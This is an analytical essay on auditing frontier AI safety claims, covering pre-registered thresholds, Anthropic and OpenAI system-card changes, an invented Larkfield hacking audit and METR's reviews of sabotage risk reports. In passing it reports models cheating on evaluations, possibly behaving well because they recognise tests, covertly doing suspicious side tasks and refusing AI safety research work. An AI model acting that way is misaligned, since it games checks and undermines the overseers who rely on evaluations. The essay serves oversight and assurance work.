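Pre-registration, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, makes selective reporting much harder. The developer could give the auditor or a regulator a dated copy of its planned evaluations, scoring rules and thresholds before it knows any results. McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample statement in which a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A higher score would require more testing, and the developer couldn't later claim that its threshold had been higher.

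*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on experts' qualitative judgments, without statistical thresholds set in advance. It proposes that researchers define, as part of the criteria for such studies, how much additional help from a model would be material.

A plan is of limited use without a record of what happened afterward, so the testing software should log every run automatically, including those that crash or that someone stops early. Otherwise, a tester could see that the first 50 answers look bad and start again with a different prompt, leaving no record of the first run.

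The developer should also record each change and the reason for it at the time. Anthropic keeps a changelog at the front of its card for Claude Opus 4.6. One entry records that a score was lowered from 53.1 to 53.0 percent because better detection found three more cases of cheating. Another records that a promise about "all future models" that exceed a certain capability now refers to "all future *frontier* models", to match the wording of an earlier card. The second change could matter more because the promise now covers fewer models. Anyone can check Anthropic's explanation against the earlier card.

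Developers can commit to a plan even though AI changes quickly, because a plan can allow for changes, provided that the developer discloses them and, where possible, makes them without knowing how they will affect the result. The researchers did this in the laboratory trial with novices. If a developer already knows the scores, it can report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

Developers also need rules for retiring an evaluation. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A developer might decide in advance to retire a hacking test once two successive models score above 95 percent, or once the answers leak. It could run both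 the old and new tests on one model so that readers can compare results from before and after the switch.

A model scoring above the danger threshold shouldn't by itself be a reason to retire a test. If the threshold is 50 percent and a model scores 70 percent, the test can still be used to distinguish between models, and the score is the warning the test was meant to provide.

### Thresholds and tests that changed between releases

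Anthropic's system cards from 2025 and 2026 document several changes to its tests. These changes are easy to find because the company disclosed them, so they don't show that it changes its tests more often than its competitors do.

Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports an "abridged evaluation" of how Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, handles harmful requests. The company ran this evaluation only in English. The model responded harmlessly 98.76 percent of the time, compared with 97.27 percent for Claude Opus 4. These results don't show whether the newer model was also safer in Spanish or Arabic.

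The most important change concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set thresholds on benchmark tasks. If a model scored below them, Anthropic could easily rule out that it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds, but still ruled the ability out, mainly based on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees believed the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, though some felt it might already be close with sufficiently powerful supporting software.

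In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that "thresholds exist for a reason". He argues that if a model does well on every test for some property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests.

Anthropic has a partial defense. The benchmark tasks were much shorter than a researcher's real projects, so, as with biology benchmarks, a high score was harder to interpret than a low one. When the model reached the thresholds, Anthropic lost its best evidence of safety, but the scores didn't show that the model was dangerous.

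The replacement evidence was weaker, however, because the people surveyed worked for the company whose model they were judging, and an outsider can't rerun their impressions like a benchmark. An auditor would want to know whether Anthropic had decided before the test what it would do if the model reached the thresholds. To its credit, Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard its policy sets for models that do have the ability.

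In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed that the company had reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now a model crosses it if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon needs to be only about as harmful as COVID-19.

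The lower level of harm makes the threshold easier to cross, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than giving significant help. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its past arguments that models fell short of the old threshold also show that they fall short of the new one. But that would be equally true if the new threshold were simply harder to cross. An auditor should therefore ask whether Opus 4.8 also falls short of the old threshold. It probably does, since Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, didn't cross it.

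Anthropic also skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants for the chemical and biological risks of Opus 4.8, again on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. A review on the forum LessWrong, *claude opus 4 8 the system card*, calls this reasoning fairly persuasive but objects to the decision, arguing that companies need to stay in the habit of doing manual tests.

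An auditor would look closely at any result that contradicts the reason for skipping tests. On one evaluation, Opus 4.8 designed DNA fragments that evaded safety screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, an older model, had not succeeded for any. Anthropic believes the grading script wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't use this evaluation to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The auditor could have a specialist regrade Mythos Preview's answers. If Anthropic is wrong about the script, its case for skipping the other tests is weaker.

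The same card also has a good example of how to change a measure. In a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they work, Anthropic added two measures that better distinguished recent models, but kept the original measures and applied its existing benchmarks to them. On the original prediction measure, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. On the new one, which covers only the top 5 percent of sequences, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. If Anthropic had replaced the old measure, readers would have seen Opus 4.8's weak result and missed the one on which it beat the 90th percentile of human participants.

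### Risks that nobody has identified

An auditor can judge how well the developer searched for risks, but can't certify that the resulting list is complete, because there's nothing to compare it with. In a good search, the developer would involve people from different fields, give them enough time and access, and record the ideas it rejected. If the last few reviewers each added a serious new risk, the developer probably stopped too early.

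Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many risks both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 serious pathways to harm and a second team lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found half of all pathways, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

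This estimate is too low if both teams have read the same papers and tend to think of the same risks. It also can't account for a risk so unfamiliar that neither team had a realistic chance of finding it. An auditor could use the estimate to show that a search was inadequate, but not that it was complete.

Incidents can reveal risks that a search missed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders analyze a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behavior.

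An audit report on coverage should therefore state when the search ended and which kinds of incident would require a new search. If a model later does something that no one had listed, users will then know that the auditor's conclusion didn't take it into account.

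## One audit worked through from claim to conclusion

In this invented case, a developer called Larkfield releases a model called Lark-3 and announces that the model doesn't materially help unskilled attackers break into company networks. As evidence, Larkfield cites 40 short hacking exercises. Lark-3 solved six of them, or 15 percent, and Larkfield had decided beforehand that 40 percent or more would be cause for concern.

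Larkfield hires an auditor to give reasonable assurance on the claim. The intended users are three insurers that cover businesses against hacking and need to decide whether to raise their prices. The auditor follows ISAE 3000, the standard in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013).

### Accepting the engagement

Larkfield's draft contract lets the auditor see the scores, but not read the transcripts or run the model. Under ISAE 3000, auditors who believe that such a limit will lead them to disclaim a conclusion must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to. The auditor explains this, and Larkfield removes the limit.

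The auditor also needs criteria. If the exercises themselves were the criterion, correct marking would leave no misstatement to report, so the auditor asks Larkfield to write down what evidence its claim needs, and the insurers comment on the draft. They settle on four criteria:

1. The tests cover the work that unskilled attackers can't do without help.
2. The tested model has every tool that a customer can give it.
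3. The scoring separates refusals from inability.
4. Larkfield sets each threshold before it knows the score, and reports every relevant result.

Larkfield believes its exercises meet these criteria. The auditor has read only a summary that mentions "a varied set of security tasks", so has no reason yet to doubt Larkfield, and accepts the engagement.

### Restating the claim

Larkfield's announcement is too vague to audit, because it doesn't define "materially" or "unskilled" or say what Larkfield is comparing the model with. After some discussion, Larkfield agrees to a more precise claim:

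> People with no security training who spend a week attacking a practice copy of a mid-sized company's network will, on average, succeed no more than 5 percentage points more often with Lark-3 and its tools than with only a search engine.

The 5 points come from the insurers, who said a larger increase would make them change their prices. An average suits them because they insure thousands of businesses. A government worried about one unusually persistent attacker would need a different claim.

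In its system card, Larkfield must not put the careful claim under a heading such as "Lark-3 is useless to hackers". The IAASB requires the auditor to read the rest of the document for material inconsistencies and raise any it finds with the company. The XRB warns that quite subtle wording changes in the unaudited text around performance information can mislead readers.

### Judging the choice

The auditor's security specialist estimates that a skilled person would need about 12 hours to break into the practice network. They would have to find a way in, gain wider access and reach something valuable, recovering from dead ends. Each of Larkfield's exercises is a separate puzzle that takes a skilled person less than half an hour. Larkfield also didn't let the model use other software during the exercises, although any customer can allow this. The exercises therefore seem to fail the first two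 criteria.

Larkfield replies that a model that can't solve short puzzles can't be much help with a long break-in. That argument is reasonable if the puzzles resemble necessary steps of a break-in and the 15 percent fairly measures how well Lark-3 solves puzzles. The auditor reruns all 40 exercises with the tools switched on. Lark-3 solves 22, or 55 percent, which is above Larkfield's threshold.

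### Checking the execution

The auditor still has to find out whether Larkfield did what it said. ISAE 3000 lists procedures such as inspecting records, recalculating figures, repeating the company's work and asking its staff questions. The auditor recounts the 40 marks, checks which version of the model Larkfield tested and looks up when Larkfield recorded its threshold. The auditor also repeats ten exercises under the original conditions, without telling Larkfield in advance which ones. The IAASB cautions that discussing detailed procedures with a client can make those procedures too predictable.

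Everything matches. Lark-3 solved six exercises, the version tested is the one on sale, and Larkfield recorded the threshold three weeks before the test. Larkfield also signs a statement that it has given the auditor all the relevant information it knows of.

The auditor tells Larkfield's board what is wrong with the exercises and asks it to either correct the claim or find better evidence.

### Faultless execution and unsuitable tests

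In the first outcome, Larkfield refuses because withdrawing the claim would lose it a large customer. The auditor then has to decide how serious the problem is. It is clearly material, since insurers who saw a score of 55 percent instead of 15 percent might well change their prices.

The auditor must also decide whether the problem is pervasive. For financial statements, IAASB's *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* counts an effect as pervasive if it isn't confined to specific items, if it affects a substantial proportion of the statements, or, for disclosures, if it is fundamental to users' understanding. By analogy, the missing tools and long tasks have a pervasive effect because they undermine the only result Larkfield offers, so the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

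A qualified opinion might be enough if Larkfield had made several claims about hacking and had good evidence for all but one. ISAE 3000 also allows a separate conclusion on each part of a report, and the level of assurance can differ between them.

Larkfield might try to avoid the adverse opinion by admitting in its own statement that the evidence falls short of the criteria. This usually wouldn't work, because the auditor would still have to give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the model and the criteria. However, if the contract specifically requires a conclusion about Larkfield's *statement*, the auditor gives an unqualified one, because the statement accurately describes the problem. The auditor also adds a paragraph drawing attention to the admission. Readers should therefore check whether an auditor's conclusion is about the model or about the developer's statement.

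### Suitable tests and a small error

In the second outcome, Larkfield withdraws its announcement for four months and runs a trial. It recruits 600 people with no security training and randomly assigns half to use Lark-3 with its tools and half to use only a search engine. Nine of the 300 people with Lark-3 (3 percent) break into the practice network, compared with six of the other 300 (2 percent). The difference is 1 percentage point, and the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 points, which is within the limit of 5.

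Larkfield also publishes the score of 55 percent on the short exercises. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider evidence that contradicts a claim as well as evidence that supports it, and this score counts against Larkfield's claim. The auditor gives the trial more weight because the claim is about what untrained people manage to do, and the trial measured that directly.

While checking the trial, the auditor finds that Larkfield's marking program failed to count a volunteer with Lark-3 who broke in by an unusual route. The correct count is 10 of 300, which raises the difference to 1.3 points and leaves the upper end of the interval at about 4 points.

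The auditor had calculated that four missed break-ins in the Lark-3 group would push the upper end above 5 points. Because some errors might go undetected, the auditor had planned the work around a stricter limit of two, a precaution that IAASB suggests. The one error found so far is within that limit, but there could be more, so the auditor replays all 585 attempts that the program had marked as failures and finds no others.

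A smaller check would not have been enough. If the auditor had replayed only 60 of the 291 recorded failures in the Lark-3 group and found one missed break-in, the best estimate for the whole group would have been about five, too many for the auditor to dismiss the error as negligible.

### Misstatements that can't be added up

A financial auditor who finds that a company overstated its income by $2 million in one place and $3 million in another can add the errors and compare the $5 million total with a single limit. Larkfield's auditor can't add the errors, because they have different units. XRB suggests identifying the aspects that matter most to users, then the important measures of each aspect, and then deciding how much error to tolerate in each measure. Measures with the same unit can share a limit, and for some measures the auditor may accept no error at all.

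For Larkfield's trial, the result might look like this:

| Larkfield's report | The auditor's finding | Error that would be material by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 300 people with Lark-3 broke in | 10 of 300 did | Four or more missed break-ins |
| Staff spent 500 hours improving the model's instructions and tools | They spent 470 hours | Fewer than 400 hours |
| "Outside experts" approved the practice network | One outside expert did | No independent approval |
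| Volunteers used the version on sale | They did | Any difference |

None of the three errors is material by itself, but the auditor must also consider them together. All three make Larkfield look better, which could be a sign of bias. But they don't change the answer to the insurers' question, because an insurer who knew about all three would still see a small difference in break-ins and a reasonable effort to bring out what the model can do. The auditor asks Larkfield to correct the errors and would give an unqualified opinion even if Larkfield didn't.

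Suppose Larkfield had also called the trial "proof" in its headline and compared Lark-3 only with an older model that did unusually badly. XRB lists misused language and misrepresented trends among the possible causes of a material misstatement. Readers might now be much more reassured than the evidence justifies, and the auditor could reasonably find the errors material when taken together. There is no formula for this. In an IAASB example, a hospital's emergency department meets three criteria for value for money and narrowly misses a fourth, and the auditor must use professional judgment to reach an overall conclusion.

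If an engineer had deliberately hidden the missed break-in, the count would be wrong by the same amount, but the auditor would have reason to distrust the engineer's other work.

The unsuitable exercises in the first outcome can't be put in such a table, because the omission of a test has no measurable size. The auditor can only ask whether knowing about the omission would likely change the insurers' decision. The answer is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because ISAE 3000 bases materiality on what users need to know.

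### Wording the conclusion

The sample wordings below are much shorter than real reports, which must also identify the criteria, summarize the work and describe any significant limits of the measurement. In the second outcome, the auditor could give an unqualified opinion:

> In our opinion, Larkfield's evidence supports its claim about Lark-3 in all material respects, under the criteria in Appendix A. The tests, scoring rules and thresholds that Larkfield chose are appropriate for that claim.

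A reader may infer that the auditor examined both the choice of tests and their execution, and that any remaining errors are probably too small to affect the insurers' decision. Readers can see from the opinion's second sentence that the auditor judged the choice of tests. The opinion doesn't cover trained attackers, people who keep trying for months, or other risks.

Now suppose that a contractor ran 60 of the 600 trial sessions and lost the records. The auditor could give a qualified opinion:

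> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing records described below, Larkfield's evidence supports its claim about Lark-3, in all material respects, under the criteria in Appendix A.

The reader may rely on the rest of the evidence but has to consider whether the exception matters for their own decision. "Possible effects" means the auditor couldn't find out whether something was wrong. If the auditor had found an error, the exception would be for its "effects".

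In the first outcome, the opinion is adverse:

> In our opinion, Larkfield's evidence does not support its claim about Lark-3. Larkfield ran and scored its exercises as it describes, but the exercises omit long tasks and the tools customers can use. With those tools, the model solved 22 of the 40 exercises instead of 6.

The reader shouldn't rely on the claim, but can't infer from the adverse opinion that it is false. Lark-3 is the same model in both outcomes, and in the second outcome a good trial supports the claim. The adverse opinion is still correct in that case, because Larkfield made the claim without enough evidence.

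If Larkfield had agreed to full access and then refused to hand over the transcripts, the auditor might have to issue a disclaimer:

> We do not express an opinion on Larkfield's claim. Larkfield did not give us the transcripts, and we could not obtain enough evidence in any other way.

The reader learns that Larkfield withheld evidence, but nothing about whether the claim is true. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor who has already found a material misstatement can't cite the missing transcripts as a reason to omit it, because ISAE 3000 requires the report to describe both problems.

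A limited-assurance conclusion takes a negative form:

> Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that leads us to believe Larkfield's evidence fails to support its claim. We did less work than reasonable assurance requires, so our assurance is substantially lower.

Readers need the summary of the auditor's work because how much they may infer depends on that work. An auditor who only interviewed staff and looked for odd patterns could easily have missed the volunteer's unusual route into the network. But that auditor should have noticed that Larkfield's original exercises were all short, just by reading them. If something suggests a material misstatement, the auditor has to investigate further even under limited assurance.

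For agreed-upon procedures, the report contains only findings:

> We counted six correct answers in the 40 transcripts. We compared the version of the tested model with the version on sale, and they matched. We express no opinion or conclusion.

A reader may infer only these two facts. IAASB's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* covers non-financial subjects, so a firm could use the standard for a hacking test. IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018) explains that practitioners who perform the same procedures are expected to get the same results. Practitioners can meet that expectation when counting answers, but not when deciding whether the exercises resemble a break-in. According to AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, the practitioner doesn't assess materiality or the risk of a wrong conclusion when choosing the procedures, and so can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient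 for a conclusion. In the first outcome, Larkfield could get this report with no unfavorable findings.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two reports with the same wording can rest on very different amounts of access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers the difference. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
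|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Some, with heavy reliance on what the company states | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff | Moderate, based mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
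| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several audit teams and short-notice inspections | High even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

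They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

The labels could confuse people who know accounting standards. An accountant's limited assurance requires suitable criteria, whereas AAL-1 depends mostly on time and access. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

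More access lets an auditor verify more, but it doesn't change what a test measures. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor reports repeating the company's own capability tests and checking that the company followed its release rules. An auditor could truthfully write the same about Larkfield's original exercises, because they can reproduce the six correct answers and Larkfield followed its own threshold. An AAL-3 auditor with access to the model's full internals and every log could confirm the same score and still overlook the missing long tasks. An AAL-1 auditor who asked how customers use Lark-3 could switch on the tools and find the problem in a day.

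Beyond access, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect the validity of tests. They warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion by treating one part of a system as the whole. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in an isolated chat may still enable harm when other software links many of its actions together. They also warn that it is easy to audit whatever is most legible instead of what matters most for risk, and Larkfield's exercises are very legible because each has one right answer.

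Access can still help an auditor judge the choice of tests. At AAL-2, the auditor may discover that Larkfield ran other hacking tests and reported only the best result. The auditor can also remove the model's safeguards to find out what it could do if they failed. But to see that a half-hour puzzle differs from a 12-hour break-in, the auditor needs a threat model and someone who understands hacking.

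### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reasoning behind a test more directly. It proposes a standard format for the context readers need to interpret an AI evaluation, presented either as a separate document or as part of a system card. The format covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

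The card should justify the link between the tested capability and the evaluation's goal. For its original exercises, Larkfield might write, "Breaking into a network requires solving puzzles like these, so a model with a low score can't help much." It would then have to list its assumptions, including that attackers won't connect the model to other software. Any insurer who knows how customers use Lark-3 could then see that that assumption is wrong.

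Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organizations from 2023 to 2025. Each report received a score from 0 to 2 on each part of the card, and the average was 0.86. Reports did better on limitations (1.30) and justifications (1.10) than on assumptions (0.56), which eight of the 20 didn't address. The reports scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how auditors were selected and paid (0.15).

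These grades measure how thoroughly organizations reported their work, not how well they did it. A report gets full marks for review even if it says that nobody reviewed the evaluation, as long as it explains why. Larkfield's card could therefore get high grades even though its exercises were unsuitable. An expert reader might spot the problem from the card, but other readers would still need an auditor to take responsibility for a conclusion.

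Staufer and colleagues also want the card to state what would make the evaluation obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. This would fill a gap in ISAE 3000, which doesn't require the auditor to keep checking after the date of the report, only to respond if they learn of facts that might have changed it. If Larkfield later lets Lark-3 work unattended for days at a time, the trial will no longer represent what customers can do. The auditor could state in the report that the insurers would no longer have reason to rely on it after such a change.

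## What outside reviewers of AI developers have examined so far

Real outside reviews have been less formal than the Larkfield audit. An outside organization often runs its own tests on a model before release. Since 2025, METR has also reviewed one of OpenAI's testing methods and three written arguments by Anthropic that its models posed little risk. METR uses its own rating scales instead of an assurance standard, but it judges whether the developer chose good evidence.

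### Outside tests of the models

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company works with outsiders. In an independent evaluation, an outside organization tests a model with its own methods. In a methodology review, the organization assesses how OpenAI evaluates and interprets a risk. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and report how useful it was.

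Outside organizations tested GPT-5 on hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. Some got versions with fewer safeguards. Biologists also invented their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Work of this kind can reveal a gap in the developer's own tests. For example, an outside team might find that a model is good at fixing failed experiments when the developer tested only its knowledge of textbook biology. But the outside team doesn't have to point out the gap, and may never have seen the developer's test. SecureBio's four-day test of Astra was also an independent evaluation.

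The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has done similar testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed the UK institute among the outside testers that add a "layer of validation for key risks". In a passage quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic writes that its earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the UK institute's testing, but that this had not been much of an obstacle in its own research. The institute's tests therefore seem to have brought out a behavior that Anthropic rarely ran into, which is a good reason to have outsiders choose some of the tests.

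Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that a misconfigured test environment had let its models reach the public internet during hacking evaluations run by outside labs. An auditor who relies on an outside evaluator's result would also have to check how the evaluation was run.

### The review of OpenAI's worst-case tests

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download. A criminal can therefore train the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology or hacking. Testing the model only as released would provide little evidence of how dangerous it could become, so OpenAI did the harmful training itself, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. It then measured whether the model reached the "High" risk level in the company's safety policy.

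Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat OpenAI's work, so OpenAI asked METR and other reviewers to assess its method instead. METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model OpenAI had trained in the same way. After meeting the researchers, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

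Two of METR's urgent requests concerned problems like those in the biology quiz. METR asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, and OpenAI published results for a version of the model that it had trained only to stop refusing. METR also asked OpenAI to describe more clearly the attacker it had in mind, including the attacker's computing power and expertise, and OpenAI did so in its paper.

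METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a benchmark in which a model looks for errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology evaluations, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as High risk. METR asked OpenAI to check the benchmark further and to use training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data.

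OpenAI was less forthcoming about its thresholds. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model as High risk, and OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes evaluation results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had pre-registered thresholds for biological and chemical risk internally. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. An auditor would normally need to see the record before treating pre-registration as evidence against bias.

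By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was about criteria. It implemented only three of the other 11, and declined four of the five less urgent requests for additional evaluations. OpenAI counts nine adopted recommendations and METR counts eight, perhaps because OpenAI includes the partly addressed one. OpenAI lists what it adopted and declined in an appendix to the model card, and says it gave reasons for the refusals.

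OpenAI also decided what METR could recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, involve better elicitation or additional evaluations, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. An eight-week laboratory trial with novices, like the one by Hong and colleagues, would have been out of scope even if the claim required one. OpenAI asked METR whether OpenAI's reasons for the thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid. It also didn't ask about better-funded actors, such as a biology company that might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result for others to build on.

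In this case, METR assessed part of the choice of tests but did not audit their execution, since it read transcripts but did not repeat the training. OpenAI thought this was appropriate because focusing the reviewers on "confirmation of the claims" was more productive. METR's recommendations went further than confirming claims, and some led to changes in the tests before the final results came in.

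### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has asked METR to review whole arguments. In 2025 the company wrote a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk and concluded that it was very low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company provided an unredacted version of its report, an internal review of it, sample data from its tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

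METR agreed that the risk was low but objected to some of the evidence. Anthropic had argued, for example, that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks partly because people could easily trick it into breaking its rules. METR replied that being easy to trick is barely any evidence about reliability on complex tasks. This is an objection to construct validity, so checking how often the tricks worked would not have answered it.

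METR also thought that Opus 4 might reliably finish hour-long programming tasks if it had much more expensive supporting software, such as a program that runs the model 1,000 times and picks the most common answer. Anthropic had not published any results from such a setup. METR didn't consider this gap serious, because the software would be impractical and hour-long tasks are still far from what sabotage would require.

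An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues, mostly because Anthropic revised its report or answered METR's questions. The published version therefore shows fewer of the original weaknesses, although METR discloses the earlier totals.

The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the evidence.

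One of METR's concerns was that many of the tests Anthropic used to look for harmful goals put the model in invented situations, which METR expects models can recognize as artificial. A model might then behave well because it knows it is in a test. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happens and how it affects behavior. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested that it could have missed other things. And Anthropic hadn't said how much misbehavior, or what kind, would have counted against its conclusion.

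METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR believed it was still feasible to build tests that would establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and recommended that Anthropic do so.

METR also learned of a problem with the execution of one test. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological flaws and that the model probably does worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws.

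Anthropic revised this report as well, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a testable form. Even after the revision, METR found relatively few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR examined the survey most closely in its third review of Anthropic, in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research in any field. Its main evidence was the survey, whose most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

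METR obtained the questions and found several problems. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance of less than 50 percent. The survey would have given the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40 percent or 0.1 percent.

Five of the 16 had also first given a more worrying answer. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. It pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) notes in the summary of its original review that Anthropic counted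 this missing answer as a negative.

The problems fall on both sides of the line between execution and choice. The last column draws largely on METR's recommendations.

| Problem with the survey | Execution or choice | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Execution | Correct the report |
| The report left out that the question assumed only "modest" improvements | Execution | Add the word |
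| The lowest answer was "less than 50 percent" | Choice | Offer "less than 1 percent", or let people give any figure |
| The title and wording hinted at a reassuring answer | Choice | Use neutral wording |
| Only 16 people took part | Choice | Survey more people |
| People are often poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Choice | Add other evidence, such as how quickly algorithms are improving |

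METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. The second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits the first two problems in the table because Anthropic could fix them by changing a few words. The other four remain because the survey could still be weak evidence even if Anthropic reported it accurately.

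Besides the survey, METR examined the choice of risks. Anthropic used the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR didn't investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

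METR concluded that the evidence in the report was not enough to show that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own test results and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's original report, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

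An accountant might have reported METR's finding quite differently. METR found no critical issues because it calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. In the Larkfield case, the auditor gave an adverse opinion because the developer's evidence didn't support its claim, whether or not the claim was true. By that standard, METR's finding looks much closer to an adverse opinion than its ratings suggest. A reader who skims METR's table will see "Agree" beside the main claim and could easily miss that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

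### The September pledges and the OpenAI dismissals

In each of these reviews, the developer chose which method or report to submit. Evaluators who work inside a company might find problems that no report mentions. Anthropic pledged on September 12, 2026, to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do the same.

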